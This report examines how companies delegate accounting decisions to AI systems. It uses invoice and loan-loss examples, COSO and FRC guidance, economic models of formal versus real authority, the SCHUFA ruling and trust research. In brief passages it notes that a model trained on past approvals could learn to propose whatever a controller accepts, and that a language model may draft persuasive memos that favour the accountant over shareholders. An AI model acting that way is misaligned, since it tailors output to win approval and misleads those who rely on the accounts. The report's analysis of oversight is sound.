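# Delegating accounting decisions to AI systems: authority, trust and accountability

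## What AI accounting systems do and who normally decides

Accounting means recording what a business owns, owes, earns and spends, and reporting it to outsiders such as shareholders, lenders and tax authorities. Companies have used software to keep these records for decades. For most of that time, the software did arithmetic and followed rules, while people decided things like which account a cost belonged in, whether a bill was genuine and how much of the money lent to customers would not be repaid. Software that uses machine learning or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) now proposes many of those decisions and, in some companies, carries them out. In this report, an AI accounting system is any such software that proposes, makes or checks accounting entries, estimates or audit findings.

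Lehner, Ittonen and colleagues argued in *Artificial intelligence based decision-making in accounting and auditing* (2022) that for an AI accounting system to have agency, which they gloss as "agreed power", somebody must formally give it the power to make decisions, and the people who follow its recommendations must trust it. Judging that claim requires knowing what the decisions are and who makes them when no AI is involved. Two examples show most of this: a supplier's bill and a bank's estimate of the loans that will not be repaid.

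### A supplier invoice

Suppose a food manufacturer orders $4,800 of cardboard boxes. A purchase order records what it ordered, and the warehouse makes a delivery note of what arrived. When the invoice comes in, a bookkeeper enters the supplier, date, amount and tax, then codes it by choosing the account (packaging, say, not office supplies), the department and the month the cost belongs to. The bookkeeper then compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, a step called matching. If the supplier has billed for 1,000 boxes when only 900 arrived, the bookkeeper flags the invoice as an exception for someone to investigate. The manager whose budget bears the cost then approves the invoice, up to a limit set by company policy, and larger sums need approval from someone more senior.

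Nobody posts the invoice until then. Posting means entering a transaction in the ledger, the company's full set of accounts. Each entry has two equal sides, in this case $4,800 more in packaging costs and $4,800 more owed to the supplier. The invoice changes the company's reported costs and debts only once someone posts it. When the company pays some weeks later, a second entry removes the debt and reduces cash by the same amount. Somebody other than the bookkeeper should release the money.

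That last precaution is called segregation of duties, which means dividing work so that no one person can set up a supplier, approve its invoices, record them and pay them. Someone who could do all four could invent a supplier and keep the payments. Segregation of duties is part of internal control, the policies, checks and oversight that give a company reasonable assurance that its operations work, its reports are reliable and it is complying with the law. The controller, the senior accountant in charge of the ledger, reviews unusual entries and closes the books each month. Above the controller, the chief financial officer (CFO) takes responsibility for the financial statements. At a company listed in the United States, the CFO and the chief executive both sign a certification of those statements. In a very small business, the bookkeeper and the owner may be the only people involved.

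Most of this is routine, though coding involves small judgments that are easy to miss. If the bookkeeper charges a machine part to repairs, the company deducts the whole cost from this year's profit; if she records it as equipment, the company spreads the cost over several years. One such error is seldom material. An error is material if its size or nature could reasonably change a decision by someone who uses the financial statements. A $4,800 mistake is trivial for a company that earns $50 million a year, but the same mistake on ten thousand invoices comes to $48 million.

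### A loan-loss allowance

Someone can look up the right answer for the invoice, but a bank's loan-loss allowance has no right answer to look up on the day the bank reports it. A bank that has lent $200 million knows that some borrowers will default but not which ones. Accounting rules require it to reduce the loans it reports by the losses it expects, and the amount of that reduction is the allowance. The allowance is a complex estimate, meaning a reported figure that rests on uncertain assumptions. *AS 2501*, the standard on estimates from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), uses similar terms and defines an accounting estimate as one that generally involves subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty.

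The bank's staff begin with data on balances, missed payments, collateral and past losses. In its simplest form the calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost on default × amount outstanding

The allowance is $1.6 million on $200 million of outstanding loans with a 2% chance of default over their life and a 40% loss on each default. If management expects unemployment to rise and raises its estimate of the chance of default to 3%, the allowance becomes $2.4 million and pre-tax profit falls by $0.8 million, although nothing in the loan files has changed. Banks calculate the allowance by groups of loans and with more elaborate models, and management often adjusts the result by hand for something the model has missed, such as a flood in one region. Typically the controller and the head of credit risk review the assumptions in a committee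 and the CFO approves the figure, which counts as management's estimate whatever tool produced it.

The external auditor, an outside accounting firm, then gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material error. The engagement partner, a senior auditor at the firm, leads the work and answers for the opinion. In Britain the partner signs the audit report by name on the firm's behalf. In the United States the firm signs the report and names the partner in a separate filing.

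Auditors must base their opinion on audit evidence, the information they gather to support their conclusions, such as bank confirmations, contracts and their own recalculations. For estimates, the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID 19 Environment* (2020) lists the three approaches in the US standard, which auditors may combine. They can test the process the company used, develop an independent expectation and compare it with the company's estimate, or look at what happened after the reporting date. For the bank, that would mean questioning the 2%, running a separate model, or checking which borrowers stopped paying in the following weeks.

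Testing the bank's own process keeps the auditor closest to the bank's reasoning, which is a known danger. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on estimates warns that cognitive bias can lead auditors to anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Professional scepticism, an attitude that combines a questioning mind with a critical assessment of the evidence, should prevent this. An auditor who remains unpersuaded can press for a different figure or qualify the opinion, but does not set the allowance.

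### Four kinds of software

"AI" in sales material for accounting products covers at least four different things, and the invoice shows how they differ.

Fixed-rule automation follows a programmer's instructions and does not learn. It might code every bill from a given supplier to packaging, or approve any invoice within 2% of the order price. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), excludes such tools from its definition of AI. COSO is a US private-sector body whose internal control framework is the one companies most commonly use. Predictive models learn a pattern from thousands of past invoices or loans and return a category or a number, such as "packaging, 94% confidence" or a 2% chance of default.

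Language-model assistants take instructions in ordinary language and return text. An accountant might ask one to pull the payment terms out of a contract or draft a memo defending an allowance. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines agents as systems that can orchestrate and execute multiple tasks toward a goal with some autonomy. An invoice agent could read an email, find the purchase order, write to the warehouse about missing boxes and send a corrected bill for approval, without anyone prompting each step.

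Actual products mix these. The FRC guidance describes a hypothetical tool that helps auditors choose which sales contracts to test. A language model extracts terms that may signal risk, such as refunds or contingent payments, and evaluates those that need interpretation. An ordinary calculation then turns the results into a risk score, and the contracts above a set score become the auditor's sample. The tool performs several steps alone and can refer a doubtful clause to a person, but people designed the whole workflow.

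The FRC also lists a humbler component, the connector that lets a system send email or write to a transaction system. This matters more than it may seem to. Without a connection to the ledger, the most capable model can only recommend an entry, while a crude rule that has the connection will post one. (Whether a connection of that sort amounts to authority is a further question.)

### Capability types and stages

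COSO classifies generative AI by what it does, reasoning that product names change too fast to be useful. Its guidance came out on 23 February 2026, and Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) recommends treating it as an addition to COSO's 2013 framework, not a rulebook. The eight types follow the path from raw data to decision. COSO does not say which types advise and which act, so the right-hand column below sorts them by whether the output normally takes effect before a person accepts it.

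| COSO capability type | Example in accounting | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reads the supplier, date and line items from an invoice | Acts on data |
| Data transformation and integration | Converts several carriers' cost files into one format | Acts on data |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matches invoices to purchase orders and posts the matches | Acts on the ledger |
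| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Pulls balances, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up work | Acts on tasks |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Proposes a cash-flow forecast or a default rate | Only advises |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flags duplicate supplier records | Only advises |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condenses a new accounting rule | Only advises |
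| Human–AI collaboration | Answers an accountant's questions in a chat window | Only advises |

The distinction between systems that advise and systems that act is rough, because changing a setting can turn one into the other. A matching tool that shows its matches to a bookkeeper is advising, but it acts once automatic posting is switched on. COSO gives the example of an agent that posts a reconciliation only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception arises. Everything else goes to a queue for a person. Whoever sets the threshold effectively decides which invoices no person will see. Several people must approve any change to it, and COSO wants companies to extend segregation of duties to these systems by keeping the power to configure them separate from the power to approve their outputs.

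The systems that act do not necessarily have the most influence on the accounts either. The posting agent handles $4,800 at a time, whereas a model that only suggests a default rate can change the bank's profit by $0.8 million. RSM's *How embedded AI is changing financial reporting risk* (2026) notes that AI can affect the statements without posting any entries. It may be used in the pricing or inventory department, outside the finance team's control, and produce forecasts that feed into figures for which the CFO remains accountable.

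Academic writers on accounting use a coarser scale. Lehner and colleagues divide AI into assisted, augmented and autonomous, drawing on earlier work, mainly a 2020 study of audit ethics by Munoko and colleagues. Assisted AI supports a person who acts. The FRC gives a hypothetical example, a tool that summarises board minutes for an auditor who must still read them. Augmented AI handles parts of the decision, as when a model codes an invoice and a manager approves it. Autonomous AI decides which data to use, can act on its decisions and is trusted to do so.

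In 2022 Lehner and colleagues placed the autonomous stage in the more distant future, but the same article used "autonomous" for software that was already classifying loan and lease contracts under international accounting rules. The label is also hard to apply to COSO's posting agent, which executes decisions without human approval but relies on data and a threshold that people chose. It is probably best to apply the stages to one task at a time, because a single bank can have near-autonomous invoice posting and a merely assisted loan-loss allowance in the same ledger.

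### What companies and audit firms use in 2026

Nearly all the adoption figures come from firms with a commercial interest in AI, and they measure different things. The best documented are from KPMG's *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026), an online survey of 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries in March 2026. KPMG sells audits and AI services. The survey found active AI use in 75% of finance functions, compared with 30% in 2024, though the questions changed between surveys. Slightly more than half of the organisations (537) were scaling up agents or were past that stage. The sample leans towards likely adopters because respondents worked at companies with revenues of at least $250 million, and 58% of them were in technology or financial services.

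A Deloitte poll from a year earlier gives a much lower figure. *Lack of Trust Stands in the Way of Agentic AI Adoption* (O'Bannon, 2025) reports that only 13.5% of the finance and accounting professionals who responded said their organisations already used agents. Some of the difference must be growth, but the article gives no sample size and the two surveys reached different sorts of people, so the figures don't show a fourfold rise.

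BDO's *Beyond adoption* (2026), a survey of 200 finance leaders by another firm that sells audits, suggests that AI has moved from routine processing into judgment. In the survey, 99% said their organisation used AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgment that its external auditor reviews. "Inform" could cover a chatbot that helped to draft a memo as well as a model that produced the allowance. In BDO's survey the year before, as The Accountant reported it, the leading uses were data management (61%), risk detection (54%) and automated data entry (50%). The questions differed, so the comparison only suggests a shift. Perhaps more important, only 49% of the 2026 respondents said they had the documentation and processes to substantiate all their AI-assisted outputs.

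KPMG goes further and concludes that the gains are concentrated in judgment-heavy work, but its figures support this only weakly. Some 70% of respondents reported better decisions, but 64% reported more accurate forecasts and 65% a more efficient monthly close, which is largely routine. These figures all reflect leaders' impressions of their own departments.

The evidence on external audit is thinner. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes firms as adopting generative and agentic AI "at pace" but gives no figure. KPMG says its audit platform, Clara, includes AI that scores transactions as well as generative tools. According to Mondaq's *Where AI Fits In The Audit Lifecycle*, audit teams use AI to scan whole sets of transactions for outliers, extract data from contracts and search accounting standards, while people still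 set the materiality threshold and sign the report. The research firm IDC surveyed more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals for Caseware, which sells audit software. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Twee derde auditors omarmt AI, maar menselijk oordeel blijft leidend* (2026) reports a headline figure of 66% from that survey, which combines organisations that have AI in their strategy, use it in selected functions or are piloting it.

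Estimates of AI use in internal audit, the department that checks a company's controls, depend heavily on what counts as use. Help Net Security's *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (2026) reports research by the advisory firm Gartner in which 93% of audit leaders and auditors used AI to some degree, but only 15% said their department had formal uses that it ran routinely. Among 743 respondents, 60% used AI to prepare for audits, 60% used it to draft findings or reports, and 30% used it to test whether controls work, the step that can change an audit's conclusions.

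## Formal authority and real authority over an accounting decision

Lehner and colleagues claim that an AI system's agency depends on both a formal grant of decision-making power and the trust of those who follow its recommendations. The claim comes from their discussion of a model by the psychologist James Rest, in which people act ethically if they notice a moral issue, judge what is right, want to do it and then carry it out. Agency matters at the last step. Lehner and colleagues doubt that software can complete the other steps, and write that AI "lacks true agency" because people set its goals and the conditions it works under. The agency in their claim is therefore power that people grant, much like the power a company gives a new bookkeeper, and whether that power also requires trust is a separate question.

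The person with the right to make a decision often does not control what happens. A controller may have the right to approve every journal entry but no influence on most of them.

### Who decides the entries nobody reads

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right to choose a project, and an agent, who recommends one. At the start neither knows which projects are good, and at least one is so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly. Both then put effort into finding out. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and the agent has probability e.

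If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal because, on average, it leaves her better off than doing nothing. The agent then has real authority, although the principal still has the formal right to decide. This happens with probability (1 − E)e. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

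Suppose an AI accounting system proposes 1,000 journal entries, and the controller examines 100 and approves the rest unread, so E is 0.1. If the system proposes an entry every time, e is 1 and (1 − E)e is 0.9. The system then effectively decides 900 entries, although the controller's name is on all 1,000. If it leaves 5% of entries blank, e is 0.95 and its share falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 855 entries. The other 45 or so of the 900 wait for a person to fill them in.

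These figures overstate the controller's real authority because the model assumes that an informed person knows for certain which option is best, and a glance at the screen tells her much less than that. They may also understate it because they count every entry equally. If she chose the 100 largest entries and those hold 80% of the money, the system effectively decides 90% of the entries but only 20% of the value.

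How much she examines is also a choice. Let B be the principal's gain from her own preferred project, and let α be the fraction of B that she gets on average when the agent's preferred project goes ahead. Her expected gain is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort

The controller keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals the extra gain it brings, (1 − αe)B. Software has no preferences, but α can stand for how close its proposals come to what she would have chosen with full knowledge. As α rises, the extra gain shrinks and she has less reason to investigate.

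Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose the system proposes an entry 90% of the time (e = 0.9) and the controller's best choice of E is 1 − αe. With a mediocre system (α = 0.5), she examines 55% of the entries and the system effectively decides about 41%. With a good one (α = 0.98), she examines 12% and the system decides about 79%. The system's real authority nearly doubles, even though no policy or permission has changed.

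Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that shift real authority downwards, several of them familiar in finance departments. One is overload, as when a controller takes on a second subsidiary and has less time for each entry. Another is urgency, which month-end deadlines can create, because a principal who loses money by waiting makes only a cursory check. They mention that directors who wait for the papers before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Adding principals can also weaken supervision, since each may leave the checking to the others, so two approvers on the same invoice are not necessarily safer than one. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this effect depends on how steeply the burden of checking rises.

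The kind of information the agent passes on also matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify without further work, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. An invoice match that comes with the purchase order and delivery note attached is close to hard information. A 3% default rate for a bank's loans is soft, because the controller would have to redo much of the work to confirm it.

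Hard information gives even an uninformed principal some control. In a variation on their model, she refuses to approve anything until the agent has shown her evidence that rules out the worst project. A controller can do the same by rejecting every entry without a purchase order. She can prevent one sort of mistake even if she reads very few entries, so her formal authority is worth more than (1 − E)e suggests.

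### What happens to the person's incentive to look

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for delegating formal authority is that it motivates the agent. An agent whom nobody can overrule benefits more from investigating, so he investigates more. Delegation may also help to recruit or keep him. Neither reason applies to software, which reads an invoice just as carefully whether or not it has permission to post it. The remaining reason is that delegation saves the principal's time, which Aghion and Tirole describe as a scarce resource that ordinary profit figures leave out.

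The drawback of delegating does carry over. A principal who gives up formal authority has less reason to become informed, because her knowledge now counts only when the agent has found nothing. In the model, her gain from a little more effort falls from (1 − αe)B to (1 − e)B. With the mediocre system above, it falls from 0.55B to 0.1B. With the good system, it falls only from about 0.12B to 0.1B, since the controller had almost stopped looking before the company changed the rules. If the model is roughly right, formally handing a decision to a very accurate system may change little about how people behave, because most of the change came earlier, while they still held the right to refuse.

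Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans studied a closely related problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The organisation is the principal and chooses whether a human employee or an AI makes the final decision. The AI's choices may fit the organisation's aims better than the employee's do. But the employee has to put effort into learning what each option would yield, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide anyway. An organisation that wants that effort is more likely to give the employee authority, even if the employee's choices fit its aims less well. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or even adopt a biased one.

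A company may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI system because employees investigate less when their findings are less likely to affect the decision. Suppose a bookkeeper investigates doubtful invoices, and the AI settles 80% of them whatever she finds. Her work then affects only the other 20%. If the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, she will do a fifth as much as she would if every finding counted. The company gains accuracy on the 80% but loses some of what she would have discovered on the rest, including things that were never in the AI's data, such as a phone call from an angry supplier.

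This is theory, and it leaves out other reasons accountants look closely, such as professional duty and fear of an inspection. But it suggests that a company cannot measure its reviewers under one arrangement and assume they will behave the same way under another. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, had already considered a simpler cause, inattention. He asked what happens if a person's judgment gets worse as they monitor more kinds of situation, and drew a boundary between human oversight and machine authority that could move as prediction became cheaper.

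### How a company confers the power and takes it back

An AI system connected to the ledger has formal authority to post entries only if someone entitled to grant that authority meant to grant it. A trial account that kept its posting rights after the trial ended can change the books, but nobody has recognised its right to do so. A system can also have formal authority before it has access, as when a policy authorises automatic posting months before the IT department turns it on.

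*The Buck Stops There* (Stout, Dennis and Wells, 2014) uses an earlier definition of delegation, in which a person passes on a task, with authority to act on her behalf, but keeps control and ultimate accountability. It distinguishes software that finishes the job alone from a recommendation agent, which needs the user's approval before acting. The user can reject every option, change the instructions and try again, or do the job herself. In the paper's experiment, 94 graduate business students were more willing to hand their travel bookings to software if they kept the final approval. The experiment measured stated intentions about an imaginary product, and booking a flight is very different from closing a ledger, but the result may help explain why companies like to keep an approval step even where nobody has much time for it.

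In an invented example, a British food distributor wants an agent to post supplier invoices. The board has given the finance director authority over the accounts, and she has delegated the purchase ledger to the controller. Under a written delegation policy, the agent may post invoices that match an order and a delivery. The policy also names the agent's owner and lists what the agent may never do. COSO wants each tool to have a named owner with enough authority to change it, and suggests a responsibility matrix for the tool's prompts, data sources and rules.

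Permissions put the policy into effect. The agent has its own account, so that its entries are distinguishable from a person's. The account can read orders and delivery notes and write to the purchase ledger, but it cannot create suppliers, change bank details or release payments. The agent has a confidence threshold, like COSO's posting agent, and a value limit. An invoice that fails either test goes to a bookkeeper's queue with the documents, and with the reason for the referral so that she does not have to start again from the invoice.

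An agent's instructions also affect which decisions it can make. If someone changes its prompt from "match to a purchase order" to "match to a purchase order or a contract", the agent can decide more invoices with the same permissions. COSO therefore treats prompts and data connections as controlled settings, with a version history, approvals and a plan for restoring the previous version. A supplier's update raises the same problem but is harder to notice, since a new model may be making the decisions under the old model's account. COSO recommends that companies reassess the risk before such a change affects operations, which may mean requiring suppliers to give notice.

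The log should contain enough detail to reconstruct a decision later. For systems in areas of significant impact, the items COSO lists for logging are the prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plug-ins. The distributor would also want to record the limit and threshold in force on the day of the decision, and whether a person opened the entry before it was posted.

Disabling the AI system's account stops new entries, but the old ones remain in the ledger until someone reverses them. Under what Aghion and Tirole describe as contingent delegation, the agent acts without prior approval, and the principal steps in afterwards only when the damage exceeds the burden of intervening. Reversing a wrong entry before the month closes might take the distributor's bookkeeper ten minutes. After the company has published its annual accounts, it might mean correcting them in public.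 The power to reverse a decision therefore loses value with time, and smaller errors stay in the books because they aren't worth correcting.

Companies can decide in advance when to revoke a system's authority, so that its owner doesn't have to argue about whether repeated errors are a coincidence. In an example from COSO, the owner of a forecasting model retrains it or returns to an earlier version if its forecasts miss actual results by more than a set tolerance for two periods in a row.

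### Where to set the limit

The distributor still has to choose its value limit. Review of an entry pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the entry is wrong, d the chance that review catches the error, L the loss if the error stays, and c the cost of the review. Suppose 2% of the agent's entries are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each review takes £4 of a bookkeeper's time. The break-even loss is 4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about £333. If less than that is at stake, the company saves money by letting the entry through.

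This condition simplifies Aghion and Tirole's. When the system always proposes something, the principal's expected gain from looking, (1 − αe)B, becomes the chance of a bad proposal times the damage, or p × L. In their model the principal learns either everything or nothing, so their condition doesn't include d. Real reviewers miss things, and how many they miss is an empirical question.

Suppose the distributor receives 1,000 invoices a month, 600 small and 400 larger. An error would cost it £100 on a small invoice and £2,000 on a larger one.

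| Policy | Cost of review | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | £0 | £17,200 | £17,200 |
| Review everything | £4,000 | £6,880 | £10,880 |
| Review the 400 larger invoices | £1,600 | £7,600 | £9,200 |

Reviewing every invoice is more cautious but costs £1,680 a month more than reviewing only the larger ones. Most of the remaining loss comes from errors that reviewers miss in the invoices they check, so a better review procedure could save more than adjusting the limit.

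L is the loss from an error, which usually differs from the invoice amount. Coding a £3,000 bill to the wrong department may cost almost nothing, while paying it twice could cost the full £3,000. If a typical error costs a tenth of the invoice amount, a £333 loss implies an invoice of about £3,330.

The result also depends heavily on p. If the agent's confidence scores are accurate, a match at 94% confidence has a 6% chance of being wrong and is worth reviewing above about £111. At 99.5% confidence, the figure is about £1,333. A single rule combining confidence and value would make more sense than a separate limit and threshold, though the scores may not be accurate.

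When d falls, more invoices go through unread under the formula, which is perverse because the invoices are no safer. If tired reviewers catch only 20% of errors, for example, the break-even loss rises to £1,000. The formula measures the value of the review the company actually has, so a high limit may be a reason to fix the review.

It also treats errors as independent, and software errors often aren't. A misread tax rule could put the same £50 mistake on 10,000 invoices, each far below the limit, and lose £500,000. Dishonest suppliers who learn the limit will bill just under it. The distributor can partly address both problems by also reviewing a random sample of small invoices, which is the only way it can keep checking that p is 2%. The sample has to be fairly large, because finding no errors in 100 entries is still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an error rate of almost 3%.

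The formula adds little for the bank's loan-loss allowance. In the earlier example, moving the default rate by one percentage point changed profit by $0.8 million, so review is worth its cost under almost any assumptions. The bank also has no value for d, because nobody can count the reviewers' successes until the loans have been repaid or defaulted.

### Hard cases

Three-way matching, which uses fixed rules to compare an invoice with its order and delivery note, is the oldest of these arrangements. If the rule passes any bill that agrees within 2%, the person who wrote it could have described what would happen to any invoice, and she made the decision when she wrote the rule. On a $4,800 order, she decided that a supplier could overcharge by $96 without anyone asking why. Applying (1 − E)e mechanically would give the software nearly all the real authority, because nobody reads the bills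 that pass. That seems wrong, since Aghion and Tirole built their model for non-routine decisions, in which nobody can describe the possible projects in advance.

The answer changes if the company replaces the rule with a predictive model that links "Smith Pkg Ltd" to an order from Smith Packaging because the names are similar. People chose the training data and the threshold, but nobody specified that match. The model selects it, so the model has real authority within those limits. A useful test of who has real authority is whether someone who knew the instructions could have worked out the outcome without running the system.

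A system whose recommendations people accept 99% of the time is harder to classify, because that rate is possible whether or not the system has real authority. One controller checks all 1,000 proposals, finds ten errors and rejects them. Another opens only 20, rejects ten and approves 980 unread. Both have accepted 990. The first controller's system has no real authority, since she would have reached the same entries without it, while the second's effectively decides 98% of the entries. Because the second controller rejected half of the proposals she opened, the unread ones may well contain many errors too, unless she had good reason to expect more errors in the 20 she picked.

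Aghion and Tirole warn against reading too much into how often a superior overrules a subordinate, because subordinates avoid proposing what they expect the superior to reject. A model that learns from past approvals could similarly come to propose whatever the controller tends to accept. She would then reject fewer proposals even if her influence had grown. Interpreting the acceptance rate therefore requires other evidence, such as which entries she opened and whether she looked at the documents before she saw the proposal.

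An employee may be allowed only to confirm the system's entries, either because her screen has an "approve" button and no way to reject or edit, or because company policy tells staff to follow the system. Even if she examines every entry and knows that some are wrong, she cannot stop them. She lacks formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's terms, because the principal in their model can always overrule. Her approval records only that she was shown the entry. The second controller above, by contrast, could reject any entry if she had the time.

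Many real arrangements fall between these two. The employee may be able to reject an entry, but only by filling in a form that takes 20 minutes and asking her manager to sign it. At the same hourly rate as before, a normal five-minute review costs £4 and the form alone costs £16. She has the right to reject entries, but will sensibly use it only for large mistakes.

### When a score counts as a decision

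European law has dealt with a similar problem in credit scoring. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it had calculated it, but kept the details secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

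In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The referring German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

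The Court reasoned partly that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. Under the Court's reading, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The German court still had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

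The ruling depends on what the bank did with the score rather than on its formal right to refuse a loan, which it always had. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* similarly argues that whether a score has the required effect depends mainly on how lenders treat it. The Court set no required rate of agreement, however, and as already described, a high rate does not prove that a bank relied on the score. A bank that investigated every applicant thoroughly and happened to agree with SCHUFA would refuse the same people as a bank that simply followed the score. The Court did not have to distinguish the two situations because the question put to it already stated that the lender drew strongly on the score.

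Article 22 has limited reach in accounting, mainly because it protects natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. An agent that blocks a limited company's invoice is not making a decision about a natural person. On most readings, neither is a model that estimates a default rate for a whole group of loans, even if it uses borrowers' personal data. The rule could matter when a system refuses credit to a sole trader or rejects an employee's expense claim, if the effect on that person is serious enough. It does not give shareholders a right to object to an automated journal entry.

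Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the proposed change to the article's structure. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

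### COSO's line between using and relying

COSO draws a similar line to the Court's for internal control over financial reporting. Under the working definition in its 2026 guidance, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of reliance, which is acting on what a system produces. A company could therefore use AI-generated matches every day without relying on them in COSO's sense.

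COSO illustrates the difference with journal entries. In its example of reliance, AI matches the entries to supporting documents, and management reviews and approves the posting using only the AI output. In its example of non-reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes all of them or a sample, and documents the review and approval. Both examples have a human approver, but only the second has a person who checks the supporting documents.

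A company that relies on the system in this sense must meet the same standards of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. COSO specifies a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, a clear rationale for sampling, a record of how the company resolved exceptions, and enough retained evidence to support the control. A company that does not rely on the system in this sense may need proportionately less evidence.

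COSO's test differs from Aghion and Tirole's in the words "or a sample". Suppose the controller with 1,000 entries redoes 100 of the matches from the original documents and writes up her work. On COSO's example, she is not relying on the system in the control sense, yet the system still effectively decides the other 900. COSO is concerned with whether management has its own evidence that the matching control works, and a well-chosen sample can supply that. The example gives no minimum sample size, though, and a wrong match among the 900 will stay in the ledger unless somebody finds it another way.

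## Trust, reliance and how each is measured

A controller who approves 900 journal entries proposed by an AI accounting system without reading them may trust the system, or she may distrust it but have no time to check. The ledger is the same in both cases, but only the first fits Lehner and colleagues' claim that agency requires trust.

### Trust, trustworthiness, acceptance and reliance

Much of the research on trust at work starts from a 1995 model by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. People base this trust on the other party's ability (skill at the task), integrity (keeping to principles they accept) and benevolence (wishing them well). John Lee and Katrina See adapted the idea to machines in 2004. They define trust as the attitude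 that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) quotes this definition.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on the task. A system that codes 99% of packaging invoices correctly but only 60% of lease contracts is trustworthy for invoices but not for leases, regardless of how its users feel. Lee and See argued that trust should match capability, which researchers call calibration. A bookkeeper who trusts the system equally with invoices and leases has poorly calibrated trust, though she will rarely notice if she seldom handles leases.

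Acceptance and reliance describe what people do. Someone accepts a recommendation when her final decision matches it, and relies on it when she bases her decision on it. In the earlier example, the controller who checked all 1,000 proposals herself and rejected ten had accepted 990 but relied on none of them.

Ability and integrity are fairly easy to apply to software. Ability can be judged by error rates, and integrity by whether the software applies the company's rules consistently. Benevolence is harder to apply because software has no goodwill. Lehner and colleagues still use the term, to mean confidence that a process people cannot understand will support human interests. Lee and See used a more concrete concept, purpose, which is what the designers intended the automation to do. Under that definition, the benevolence or lack of it belongs to the people who build and configure the system.

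This matters in accounting because those people have their own interests. A vendor that charges for each invoice processed without human help gains from a low confidence threshold. A bank's managers, choosing among several defensible models, may pick the one with the smallest allowance. A language model that drafts a persuasive memo for whatever allowance the accountant suggests helps the accountant but may harm the shareholders. A description of a system as benevolent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies towards whom.

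### Does agency need trust?

The trust half of Lehner and colleagues' claim seems to rest on this argument:

- People do not take up decisions that they do not trust.
- A power to decide is empty if nobody takes up the decisions.
- So an AI system has agency only if people trust it.

Lehner and colleagues assert the first step, writing that if people distrust AI processes running in the background, the resulting decisions "will not be taken up". They leave the step about empty power implicit. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust between people and in machines, gives some support to a much weaker claim, that a lack of trust can reduce reliance on automation.

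An agent with permission to post invoices is the clearest counterexample. Its entries reach the ledger whether or not the bookkeeper trusts it, because nobody has to accept them first. Somebody may have trusted the agent enough to give it that permission, but the claim concerns the people who follow recommendations. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats delegation as an especially strong sign of trust, since a person who delegates must trust the automation more than her own ability to do the task. That seems too strong for a finance department. A controller may know that she would code invoices better than the agent and still delegate them because her time is worth more elsewhere. She still trusts the agent in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's sense, because she willingly accepts some risk.

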